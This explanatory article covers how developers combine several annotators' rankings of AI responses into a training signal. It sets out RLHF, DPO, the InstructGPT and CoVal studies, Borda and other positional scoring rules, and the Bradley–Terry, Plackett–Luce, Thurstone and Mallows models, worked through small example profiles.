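# Positional scoring and probabilistic models for aggregating ranked human feedback

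## How people's rankings of AI responses become a training signal

In AI training, preference aggregation combines several people's judgments of a system's responses into one training signal. Developers of language models, programs that generate text in reply to a written request (the prompt), depend on such judgments because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that people recognize acceptable behavior far better than they can specify it. Developers therefore show people, called annotators, a few candidate responses and ask which they prefer. When the annotators disagree, the training procedure has to settle the disagreement. Social choice theory, the mathematical theory of voting, covers how a group can turn its members' conflicting preferences into one decision.

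### From one prompt to a trained model

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a study OpenAI ran with about 1,000 people, includes the example prompt "would universal basic income help the us economy?" A developer first has a language model answer the prompt several times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ. One might argue firmly that a basic income would help, another might weigh the evidence on both sides, and a third might offer only generalities. Annotators then rank the answers. They may well disagree on this prompt, since in the study a criterion that left the conclusion to the user and one that had the response reach its own conclusion both received positive average ratings.

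People rank only some responses, but training needs a score for every new response the model writes. A reward model provides these scores. It is a function r(x, y) that maps a prompt x and a response y to a number called the reward. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a number. They commonly split each ranking into pairs. The ranking A≻B≻C, where "≻" means "preferred to", yields A over B, A over C and B over C, and a ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs. Training then adjusts the reward model so that it tends to give the preferred response in each pair a higher reward. The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Adding ten to every reward for a prompt therefore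 doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the annotators. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the usual procedure into three phases: the developer trains a language model on examples of good answers, fits a reward model to preferences between that model's responses, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. In this last phase the language model bears the name "policy", written π(y | x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to raise the average of

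r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀ is the policy as it stood before this phase. The subtracted term penalizes drift away from π₀, and the number β sets how heavily. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and because an unchecked policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the annotators' pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x). Two responses to the same prompt share the constant, so it cancels from the difference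 between their rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on that difference. The developer can therefore write the probability of each annotator's choice in terms of the policy alone and fit the policy to the choices directly. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for whole rankings, based on the Plackett–Luce model. The policy's probabilities still imply a reward, so DPO also reduces the annotators' disagreements to one score per response.

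### Two collections of rankings

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3 to follow instructions, is the best-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the project in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. For each prompt, a contractor rated four to nine responses from 1 to 7 and then ranked them. Contractors were encouraged to rank responses of similar quality as ties. What a ranking meant also depended on the researchers' instructions, which put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data and reversed that order for the final evaluation.

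The researchers dropped ties and split each ranking into pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. They kept all pairs from one prompt together in a single training step, because the reward model had overfitted after one pass when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, since each response recurs in several pairs. They trained the final reward model on about 33,000 prompts, then used PPO to train the policies against it on about 31,000 more. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3.

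The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Screening does not seem to explain this rate, because a separate group who took no screening test agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. The data mostly doesn't show this disagreement, because Ouyang and colleagues saved money by having only one contractor label most comparisons. A typical prompt therefore had no rival rankings to combine. When two contractors ranked answers to similar prompts, their judgments were combined only in the reward model, whose parameters had to fit both rankings.

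In a further experiment, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of contractors in the group left out with 69.6%. They therefore predicted new contractors' choices almost as well as one contractor's judgment matches another's. This is little evidence of whether the models struck a fair balance where contractors differed. The researchers concede that the average preference may be the wrong target in such cases, for example when a text disproportionately affects a minority group.

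It is hard to know how closely current practice resembles this. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI-generated preferences goes into the latest models. In the most common format, according to Lambert, annotators mark on a scale which response they prefer and how strongly, but developers have often reduced these graded answers to a winner and a loser before fitting the reward model.

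OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a later study of public opinion, collected many people's rankings of the same responses, which InstructGPT mostly lacked. It had about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained the choice. After data cleaning, Hitzig and colleagues counted 986 prompts with an average of 16.7 participants each.

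The researchers used these rankings to revise the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. They wanted to know whether the public agreed with the Spec, so they had a reasoning model rank the same four responses according to it. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers drafted changes to the Spec based on these disagreements, partly by hand and partly with an automated procedure. Internal reviewers adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside. OpenAI does not describe training a reward model on the rankings, but they may still affect training indirectly, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation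 and governance.

Hitzig and colleagues at OpenAI had to aggregate rankings even without a reward model. They wanted to check whether scores built from participants' written criteria predicted what the crowd preferred, so they needed one crowd ranking per prompt. They averaged each response's position across annotators and ordered the responses by these averages. For example, a response ranked first, second and fourth by three people would get an average position of about 2.3. They applied the method to a follow-up study, in which 982 people ranked three responses per prompt, and to the original rankings of four. They acknowledge that this was one of several possible methods, writing that "There is no single 'correct' way to aggregate preferences."

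### Five annotators and three responses

Suppose five annotators rank three responses about basic income. Response A argues firmly that it would help the economy, B weighs both sides, and C offers generalities. Three annotators want a clear stance and rank A≻B≻C. The other two object to the one-sided answer and rank B≻C≻A.

Together these five rankings form a profile, the collection of all annotators' rankings of the same responses. The pairwise share of one response over another is the fraction of annotators who prefer it, and a majority preference exists where that share exceeds one half. The profile gives these results:

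| Comparison | Annotators on each side | Pairwise share of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 3–2 | 60% |
| A beats C | 3–2 | 60% |
| B beats C | 5–0 | 100% |

Developers rarely see a complete profile like this one. When only one annotator labels each comparison, as in most of the InstructGPT data, the labels are a sample of a larger population's preferences. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat the pairwise share as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to the other.

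Response A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other response. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Suppose instead that three annotators rank A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. This is a majority cycle, and it can arise even when every individual ranking is consistent. Rewards cannot reproduce a cycle because they are numbers, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C.

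The profile of five annotators contains no cycle, but it is still unclear whether A or B should receive the higher reward. Three annotators rank A first, but the other two rank it last, and nobody ranks B below second. Theorists approach such questions through axioms, which are properties that an aggregation rule must have on every profile. Under the unanimity axiom, for instance, a response that everyone prefers to another must rank above it. B must therefore rank above C here, but the axiom does not determine the order of A and B.

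The answer matters for the trained model because optimization can magnify a small difference in reward. Under the RLHF objective given above, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β). Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If training reached the optimum at that value, a reward gap of only 0.1 in A's favor would multiply the odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the same gap in B's favor would divide them by about 148.

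Positional scoring rules, such as the Borda count, give each rank a fixed number of points and order the responses by their totals. Statistical ranking models, such as Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce, treat the rankings as noisy evidence of hidden scores and estimate the scores that make the observed rankings most probable.

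## Fixed points for each rank: Borda and other positional scoring rules

A positional scoring rule for m responses is a list of m numbers (s₁, s₂, …, sₘ), called its point vector. A response earns s₁ points from each annotator who ranks it first, s₂ from each who ranks it second, and so on. Merlin (2003) gives the standard cases in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*. Plurality uses (1, 0, …, 0), so only first places count. Antiplurality, also known as veto, uses (1, …, 1, 0), so only last places matter. The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, uses (m−1, m−2, …, 1, 0).

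Multiplying every number in the vector by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the order unchanged. Any rule for three responses can therefore be rewritten so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0. The rules then differ only in s, the value of second place, which is 0 for plurality, 1/2 for Borda and 1 for veto.

### What second place is worth

In the profile of five annotators, three rank A≻B≻C and two rank B≻C≻A. Under the vector (1, s, 0), A earns 3 points, B earns 2 + 3s and C earns 2s. B therefore beats A exactly when s > 1/3.

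| Rule | s | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Tie point | 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | A and B tie, then C |
| Borda | 1/2 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | B, A, C |
| Veto | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | B, A, C |

Awarding 10, 3 and 0 points puts A first, by 30 to 29, while awarding 10, 4 and 0 puts B first, by 32 to 30. The annotators' rankings give no reason to choose one scheme over the other.

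Choosing s amounts to judging how strongly people feel. Each of the three annotators who prefer A puts B directly below it, which gives A a lead of 1 − s. Each of the other two puts A two places below B, which gives B a lead of 1. Under Borda, the two-place gap counts twice as much as the one-place gap. But the two annotators would write B≻C≻A whether they detested the one-sided answer or barely minded it.

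### The Borda total as a win rate

In a ranking of m responses, the one at rank r stands above m − r others and earns m − r Borda points. Its Borda total is therefore the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all annotators. In the example, A beats B and C three times each, for a total of 6. B beats A twice and C five times, for 7, and C beats A twice, for 2. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, defines the count both by ranks and by wins. Merlin credits Smith and the team of Fishburn and Gehrlein with proving in the 1970s that no other point vector makes the totals equal the wins.

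Each response takes part in n(m − 1) comparisons, where n is the number of annotators. That is 10 here, so B wins 70% of its comparisons, A 60% and C 20%. Each rate is the average of the response's pairwise shares, so B's 70% is the average of its 40% against A and its 100% against C. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn competitor. Their definition also allows some competitors to be more likely to be drawn than others.

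Average rank equals m − (Borda total / n), so it gives the same information as the Borda total. B's average rank is 1.6 and A's is 1.8. Hitzig and colleagues averaged positions to get a crowd ranking in the CoVal study, which is equivalent to using the Borda count, at least where every participant ranked all the responses without ties.

### Why use points at all

Anyone can check a Borda result by hand, and subtracting one annotator's points shows how much that person affected it. Every annotator gives out the same total number of points, so nobody gains influence by giving extreme answers. Borda doesn't require fitting a model, so the result doesn't depend on starting values or on an algorithm converging, and the method works with a handful of annotators as well as with thousands.

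Positional scoring also requires no theory of why people disagree. Statistical ranking models typically treat disagreement as noise, which is hard to defend for the prompt about basic income, where the annotators may want different things from an answer. The Borda count gives the same order whether their differences come from carelessness or values, although a developer who knew the cause might want to treat the two cases differently.

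*Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), a paper on language models for personal finance, uses Borda points to combine AI judges' rankings and gives more practical reasons for doing so. Every position contributes to the result, and swapping two neighboring responses changes each of their totals by only one point, so one judge's quirks have limited effect.

Positional scoring rules cannot score a response that nobody ranked, so a developer who uses them to combine people's rankings must still fit a reward model to the results.

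### Pooling groups of annotators

Suppose a developer collects rankings of the same responses in two countries, and A comes out above B in each. Reinforcement is the axiom that A must also come out above B when the developer pools the two groups. Smith (1973) required this, under the name "separability", in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*. Scoring rules satisfy it because a response's pooled score is the sum of its scores in the two groups. In CoVal's follow-up study, for instance, 685 people returned from the original study and 297 were new. If both groups gave one response a better average position than another, then all the participants together did too.

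Reinforcement rules out any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner. Suppose six annotators join the original five: two rank A≻C≻B, two rank C≻B≻A and two rank B≻A≻C. Among these six, each response takes each rank exactly twice, so any rule that treats all annotators equally and all responses equally must declare a three-way tie. Reinforcement then requires the rule to choose the same winner for all eleven annotators as it did for the original five. But a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner would switch from A to B, because A beat B by 3–2 among the five, while B beats A by 6–5 and C by 7–4 among the eleven. A defender of majority rule can reply that the six were not neutral between A and B, since four of them preferred B. The two sides disagree about whether a perfectly balanced cycle should count as no evidence.

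Young proved in 1975 that positional scoring rules are the only rules for choosing winners that satisfy four axioms. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021), in *The Borda class*, state them as follows:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which annotator submitted which ranking.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all responses alike.
- Reinforcement: if some responses win in both of two groups, exactly those responses win when the groups vote together.
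- Continuity: enough copies of one group can outweigh any fixed second group, except that the second group may break a tie.

Continuity excludes rules that use second places only to break ties in first places. Suppose 1,000 annotators rank A≻B≻C and 1,000 rank B≻C≻A. A and B tie on first places, and B wins on second places. One more annotator who ranks A first would make A the winner, however large the tied group was.

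Smith and Young proved similar theorems for rules that produce a full order, and Merlin sets out Young's proof. The proof first shows that the order of A and B can depend only on how many more times A appears than B at each rank. A profile can then be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate per rank. Reinforcement implies that if A beats B in two profiles, A also beats B in any mix of them. The profiles that favor A therefore form a convex region, with no dents or holes, and so do those that favor B. A flat boundary separates the two regions, and the coefficients in its equation are the points for the ranks. By neutrality, the same points apply to every other pair.

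The theorem doesn't determine which points to use. The schemes 10, 3, 0 and 10, 4, 0 both satisfy all four axioms but rank A and B differently. A scheme that gives more points to lower ranks also satisfies them, and excluding it requires another axiom.

### Results that single out Borda

Young showed in 1974 that the Borda count is the only rule that is neutral, reinforcing and faithful and that satisfies cancellation. A faithful rule picks a lone annotator's top choice. Cancellation means that if every pair of responses splits the annotators evenly, all the responses tie. If one annotator ranks A≻B≻C and another ranks C≻B≻A, every pair splits 1–1. The scoring vector (1, s, 0) gives A and C one point each and B 2s points, so all three tie only if s is 1/2.

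This settles the matter only if pairwise comparisons contain everything relevant. In this example, both annotators rank B in the middle. A developer who wants to avoid answers that anyone ranks last has a reason to place B first, but setting s above 1/2 to do so would violate cancellation.

Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, credit Smith with the finding that Borda is the only scoring rule under which a Condorcet winner never finishes last. In 1976, building on a proof sketch by Smith, Fishburn and Gehrlein proved that Borda is also the only scoring rule that never selects a Condorcet loser, a response that loses a majority vote to each of the others. Borda never selects one because it ranks responses by their average pairwise win rate. A Condorcet loser's win rate is below 50% against every rival, so its average is also below 50%. The average over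 all responses is exactly 50%, so at least one other response must score higher.

Doi and Nakamura recount Borda's own example of how plurality can go wrong. Of 21 voters, eight rank A≻B≻C, seven rank B≻C≻A and six rank C≻B≻A. Plurality elects A with eight first places, although A loses head-to-head to both B and C by 13–8. The Borda count gives B 28 points, C 19 and A 16.

Doi and Nakamura cite calculations by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes of how often scoring rules select a Condorcet loser with 101 voters and three alternatives. When a Condorcet loser existed, plurality selected it 4.7% of the time, veto 4.5%, and the rule with s = 0.4 only 0.1%. These figures depend on an assumed distribution of rankings, but they suggest that a vector close to Borda's would rarely select the Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura also prove that for any two scoring rules other than Borda, there is a profile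 where one selects the Condorcet loser and the other doesn't. A rule with s = 0.499 is therefore safer than plurality on average, but not on every profile.

Borda can still rank a Condorcet loser as high as second, and it can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, as happens to A in the profile of five.

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2025) gives a different argument for Borda. Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires the group's order of two responses to depend only on how each annotator orders those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it prevents a rule from accounting for how strongly people feel. The Stanford chapter describes a weaker independence condition, which also lets the result depend on how many responses each annotator places between the two. Maskin proves that only the Borda count satisfies a modified independence condition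 together with several axioms that virtually all voting rules satisfy. This argument supports Borda only if the number of responses in between indicates strength of feeling, and that number also depends on which responses the developer included.

### Ties and incomplete rankings

Annotators often leave responses tied. A natural remedy is to give each tied response the average of the points for the ranks they share. Under Borda, this is the same as counting a tie as half a win for each response, as Halpern and colleagues do. Dropping ties, as the InstructGPT team did, can make a weak preference look strong. If eight of ten annotators are indifferent between two responses and two prefer the first, the first wins 100% of comparisons when ties are dropped, but 60% when ties count as half a win.

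Annotators may also rank only their favorites. Terzopoulou and Endriss compare three ways to extend Borda to such rankings, all of which assume that the annotator likes the unranked responses less than the ranked ones. When an annotator ranks k of m responses, pessimistic Borda gives each unranked response 0 points, optimistic Borda gives it m − k − 1, and averaged Borda gives it half of that. Suppose three annotators name only A as their favorite of four responses, and two rank B≻C≻D≻A:

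| Version | Points for each response an annotator leaves unranked below A | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Averaged | 1 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Optimistic | 2 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

A comes first, ties for first or comes third, depending on how the rule treats responses that three of the annotators never ranked.

Terzopoulou and Endriss show that averaged Borda is the only one of the three that fully satisfies Young's cancellation axiom. Its scores can also still be read as win rates, with ties counted as half wins, so it seems the best default. Pessimistic Borda, unlike standard Borda, can elect a Condorcet loser. In their example, four of nine annotators rank only the same single response and the other five rank it last, yet it wins with 12 points to 10 for each of the other three.

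None of the three suits an annotator who saw only some of the responses, because not seeing a response is no evidence that it is worse. One could instead compute each response's win rate over only the comparisons that annotators made.

Lists of different lengths cause a related problem. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses, so the best of nine would earn 8 Borda points and the best of four only 3. Dividing by m − 1 puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't correct for how good the other responses are, so a mediocre response can still score 1 against three bad ones.

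### Turning totals into rewards

Using Borda scores as rewards requires choosing a scale, because training depends on the size of the gap between responses as well as their order. Borda totals of 7 and 6 describe the same result as win rates of 0.7 and 0.6. But with InstructGPT's β, a gap of 1 would multiply the odds of B against A by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, while a gap of 0.1 would multiply them by only 148. The axioms can't be used to choose between the two scales because they treat both as the same rule.

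*RRC* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) addresses this problem when a language model, rather than a group of people, compares the responses. The rewards are meant to preserve the order of the responses, with gaps proportional to differences in quality. The main method gives each response a reward equal to a constant α times the number of other responses it beats. The model compares each pair several times, the majority verdict decides the winner, and a further step removes cycles.

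Wang and colleagues argue that counting wins meets both requirements. It preserves order, but the claim about gaps is doubtful. Once the cycles are gone, the four responses in a group of four always have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether they are nearly equal or far apart. Choosing a different α doesn't help, because GRPO, a common training algorithm that Wang and colleagues say works with their method, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. This cancels α and leaves the spacing equal.

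Equal spacing may still be good enough in practice. Compared with using the judge's stated probabilities as rewards, their approach raised scores from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2, a test of chat responses, and from 8.0% to 11.2% on the harder ArenaHardV2.

### Ratings in the CoVal study

An alternative is to let people choose the numbers. In CoVal, participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. Positive ratings marked things the response should do, negative ratings marked things it should avoid, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Each participant rated six supplied criteria per prompt and could add others. Unlike points for ranks, these ratings apply to criteria rather than whole responses, and each participant chooses the numbers, so someone who uses 10 freely has more influence than someone who rarely goes above 3.

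Hitzig and colleagues combined the ratings in two ways. For the CoVal-full score, they multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They added up these values for the criteria a response met and divided the sum by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10 before the division, the same as one that a single participant wrote and rated 10. Averaging also cancels out opposing ratings, so a criterion that half the raters score 10 and the other half −10 contributes nothing.

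The simpler CoVal-core score is the share of a prompt's criteria that a response meets. The researchers used the ratings to help select up to four compatible criteria per prompt.

In the follow-up study, both scores picked the response that an individual participant preferred slightly more than 60% of the time. CoVal-full matched the crowd's Borda order on 75% of pairs, and CoVal-core on 76%. Participants were more likely to prefer the higher-scoring response when the gap in scores was larger, so the spacing had some meaning, though small gaps predicted preferences little better than chance. Since CoVal-core did as well as CoVal-full, the exact size of the ratings seems to have added little once they had helped identify the most important criteria.

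## Statistical ranking models: Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce, Thurstone and Mallows

Statistical ranking models infer numerical scores from the order in which annotators place responses, so nobody has to choose points for ranks or ask people for ratings. Most are random utility models, which assume that each response i has a hidden score sᵢ that is the same for every annotator. An annotator's impression of the response is Xᵢ = sᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random error drawn separately for each annotator and each response. The annotator ranks the responses from the highest impression to the lowest.

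If A's score is slightly above B's, most annotators prefer A, but for some, random error lowers A's perceived score or raises B's enough that they report B≻A. Such reversals become rarer as the gap between the scores grows relative to the errors. Choosing a distribution for the errors gives a formula for the probability that an annotator prefers A.

### From noise to formulas

The psychologist Louis Thurstone chose the normal distribution in 1927. If each error has standard deviation τ, the difference between two independent errors has standard deviation τ√2, and therefore

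P(A≻B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (τ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For three or more responses, the probability of a whole ranking is a multiple integral with no simple formula. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, approximated it by repeated random sampling.

The Bradley–Terry model results from a different error distribution, the Gumbel, which has a longer tail on the right. Write wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) for the strength of response i. With Gumbel errors, the probability that its impression falls below x is exp(−wᵢe^(−x)). For A to beat B, B's impression must fall below A's. The calculation multiplies the density of A's impression at x by the probability that B's falls below x, and adds up over all x:

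P(A≻B) = ∫ w_A e^(−x) exp(−(w_A + w_B)e^(−x)) dx = w_A / (w_A + w_B).

The integrand equals w_A/(w_A + w_B) times the density of a Gumbel variable with strength w_A + w_B. Any density integrates to one, so the integral is w_A/(w_A + w_B). Dividing top and bottom by w_A gives the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

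Applying the same errors to a whole ranking gives the Plackett–Luce model. Take A≻B≻C and work up from the bottom. The probability that C falls below B and B falls below x is w_B/(w_B + w_C) times exp(−(w_B + w_C)e^(−x)). The second factor is what a single response of strength w_B + w_C would give, so A in effect competes against B and C combined. The pairwise calculation then yields

P(A≻B≻C) = w_A/(w_A + w_B + w_C) · w_B/(w_B + w_C).

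The formula, read from left to right, describes an annotator who picks a favorite from all three responses with probability proportional to strength, then picks from the remaining two in the same way. Luce's choice axiom implies that the odds of picking A over B are the same whether or not C is available.

Hamilton and colleagues recount a psychological reason for choosing between the normal and Gumbel distributions, which Thompson and Singh gave in 1967. Suppose an impression comes from many small stimuli. If people average them, the impression is approximately normal, but if only the strongest counts, it usually follows a Gumbel distribution. Thurstone's model would then suit an annotator who weighs many small merits of an answer, and Bradley–Terry would suit one who judges it by its most striking feature. The choice rarely matters for pairwise data, since Hamilton and colleagues report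 that the two fitted models are usually very similar. It can matter for whole rankings. Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that normal errors fitted data from a public election and a survey of sushi preferences better than Plackett–Luce did, unless the sample was too small.

### Fitting the scores

Maximum likelihood selects the scores under which the observed data are most probable. If the comparisons are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the loss that training minimizes:

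L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences. A comparison adds about 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal, almost nothing when the preferred response is far ahead, and about 3 when it is 3 points behind.

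The profile of five annotators (three A≻B≻C, two B≻C≻A) contains 15 comparisons. If all three scores start at 0, each response's expected number of wins is 5 out of 10, but A wins 6, B 7 and C 2. The slope of the loss with respect to a response's score is its expected number of wins minus its actual number. The first step of gradient descent therefore changes the scores of A, B and C in proportion to 1, 2 and −3. Gradient descent then recalculates the expected wins and repeats until they match the actual wins for every response. The loss is convex, so it cannot get stuck at a worse solution. Relative to A's score, B's ends at about 0.31 and C's at about −1.24.

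The data determine only differences between scores, so the model needs a constraint, such as holding one score fixed. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend making the scores sum to zero instead, which minimizes the total variance of the estimates. Fixing the score of a badly chosen reference response can spread that response's uncertainty to the others. The assumed size of the errors sets the unit of measurement, so a gap of 1 always means odds of e to 1, or a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response. Bradley–Terry rewards therefore have a defined scale, which Borda totals lack.

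Plackett–Luce uses the rankings whole. The likelihood of the profile is

[w_A · w_B/(w_B + w_C)]³ · [w_B · w_C/(w_A + w_C)]²,

with strengths that sum to one. The maximum lies at about 0.53 for B, 0.32 for A and 0.15 for C. For larger problems, David Hunter published an iterative method in 2004 that never lowers the likelihood from one step to the next, and *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) credits Hunter with proving that it converges.

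The next table compares the annotators' preferences with the probabilities from the fitted models. The Thurstone column comes from fitting a model with normal errors to the same 15 comparisons.

| Comparison | Annotators | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 77% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 83% | 78% |

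All three models put the chance of preferring A to B well below one half, although 60% of the annotators prefer A. Bradley–Terry predicts that 42% prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C, while the actual share is 60% in both cases. Both predictions are wrong, but their sum matches the actual total of 120%. Matching each item's total is also why Bradley–Terry reproduces the Borda order when annotators compare every pair equally often. Plackett–Luce predicts that 32% of annotators rank A first, but 60% do. It gives A a low strength because two annotators ranked B first and then chose C, a weak item, over A.

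No other choice of scores would remove the error. Bradley–Terry requires the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C to equal the odds of A over C. Nobody in the profile prefers C to B, so B's odds over C are infinite and A's odds over C should be too, but they are only 3 to 2. A thousand annotators in the same proportions would produce the same scores and the same error. At InstructGPT's β, fully optimized training on these scores would multiply the odds of B against A by several million.

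### When a finite solution exists

Suppose the two dissenters had ranked B≻A≻C. C would then lose all ten of its comparisons, and lowering its score would always improve the fit, so its best score would be minus infinity. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the best scores are all finite exactly when, however the responses are split into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other. Wu and colleagues restate this condition in terms of a graph. If an arrow is drawn from each response to every response it has beaten, it must be possible to follow the arrows from any response to any other.

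The running profile meets the condition. C never beats B, but C beats A twice and A beats B three times, so a chain of wins leads from C to B. Comparing every pair does not guarantee finite scores, because a response that never loses gets an infinite score, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that the same condition determines whether scores fitted to whole rankings are finite, under both Plackett–Luce and normal errors.

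Reward-model data would usually fail the test if each response had its own free score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that annotators typically compare each response with only one other, and only once. The winner's estimated score would then be infinitely far above the loser's. Responses to different prompts are never compared, so the data contain no information about their relative scores.

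Regularization keeps the scores finite by penalizing extreme values, or equivalently by adding weak evidence that the responses are similar. One method adds fictitious wins to the data. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adjusts the win counts in a similar way and shows that a unique solution then always exists. If A has beaten B in their only comparison, adding half a win to each side makes the odds 1.5 to 0.5 and the score gap 1.1, while adding a tenth of a win to each makes the gap 2.4. When data are this sparse, the size of the gap depends largely on how much regularization the developer chooses.

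The effect is milder when there are more data. Adding a fictitious win in each direction for every pair in the running profile lowers B's score from 0.31 to 0.20 and raises C's from −1.24 to −0.82, without changing the order. Bayesian fitting works similarly by starting from a prior distribution over the strengths. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) develops this approach for both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce. Azari Soufiani and colleagues think such a prior is hard to justify in many voting problems, presumably because it adds an opinion that no voter expressed.

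### Mallows: distance from a central ranking

The Mallows model has no scores. It assumes a central ranking ρ₀ and makes every other ranking ρ less likely the further it lies from the center:

P(ρ) = φ^d(ρ, ρ₀) / Z(φ), with φ between 0 and 1.

Here d is a distance, and Z(φ) makes the probabilities of all rankings sum to one. The most common choice is the Kendall distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings order differently. The distance between A≻B≻C and B≻C≻A is 2, because they order A and B differently, as well as A and C. If φ is 0.5, each additional pair ordered differently halves the probability.

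For n annotators, the log-likelihood is D · log φ − n · log Z(φ), where D is the sum of the distances from the annotators' rankings to the center. Z(φ) is the same for every center because relabeling the responses turns any center into any other without changing the distances. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) uses this fact to reduce the search for the center to minimizing D, which maximizes the likelihood because log φ is negative. With Kendall distance, the ranking that minimizes D is the Kemeny ranking, which contradicts as few of the annotators' pairwise preferences as possible.

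In the running profile, A≻B≻C contradicts four preferences, two from each dissenter. B≻A≻C contradicts five, B≻C≻A contradicts six, and the other three rankings contradict at least nine. The Mallows model therefore puts A first, whereas Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and Plackett–Luce all put B first. The best value of φ is about 0.43, which implies that 70% of annotators prefer A to B. The model's large error is in the probability of B≻C≻A, which it puts at only 8% although two in five annotators gave that ranking.

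The models give different results because they use B's 5–0 win over C differently. In Bradley–Terry, the win raises B's estimated strength, which also favors B over A. Under Mallows, it doesn't affect the comparison between A and B, since A≻B≻C and B≻A≻C both place B above C. Bradley–Terry's inference is reasonable if a single scale of quality underlies all the judgments. If the annotators dislike C for being vague and disagree about A because it takes a side, B's win over C is weak evidence of how B compares with A.

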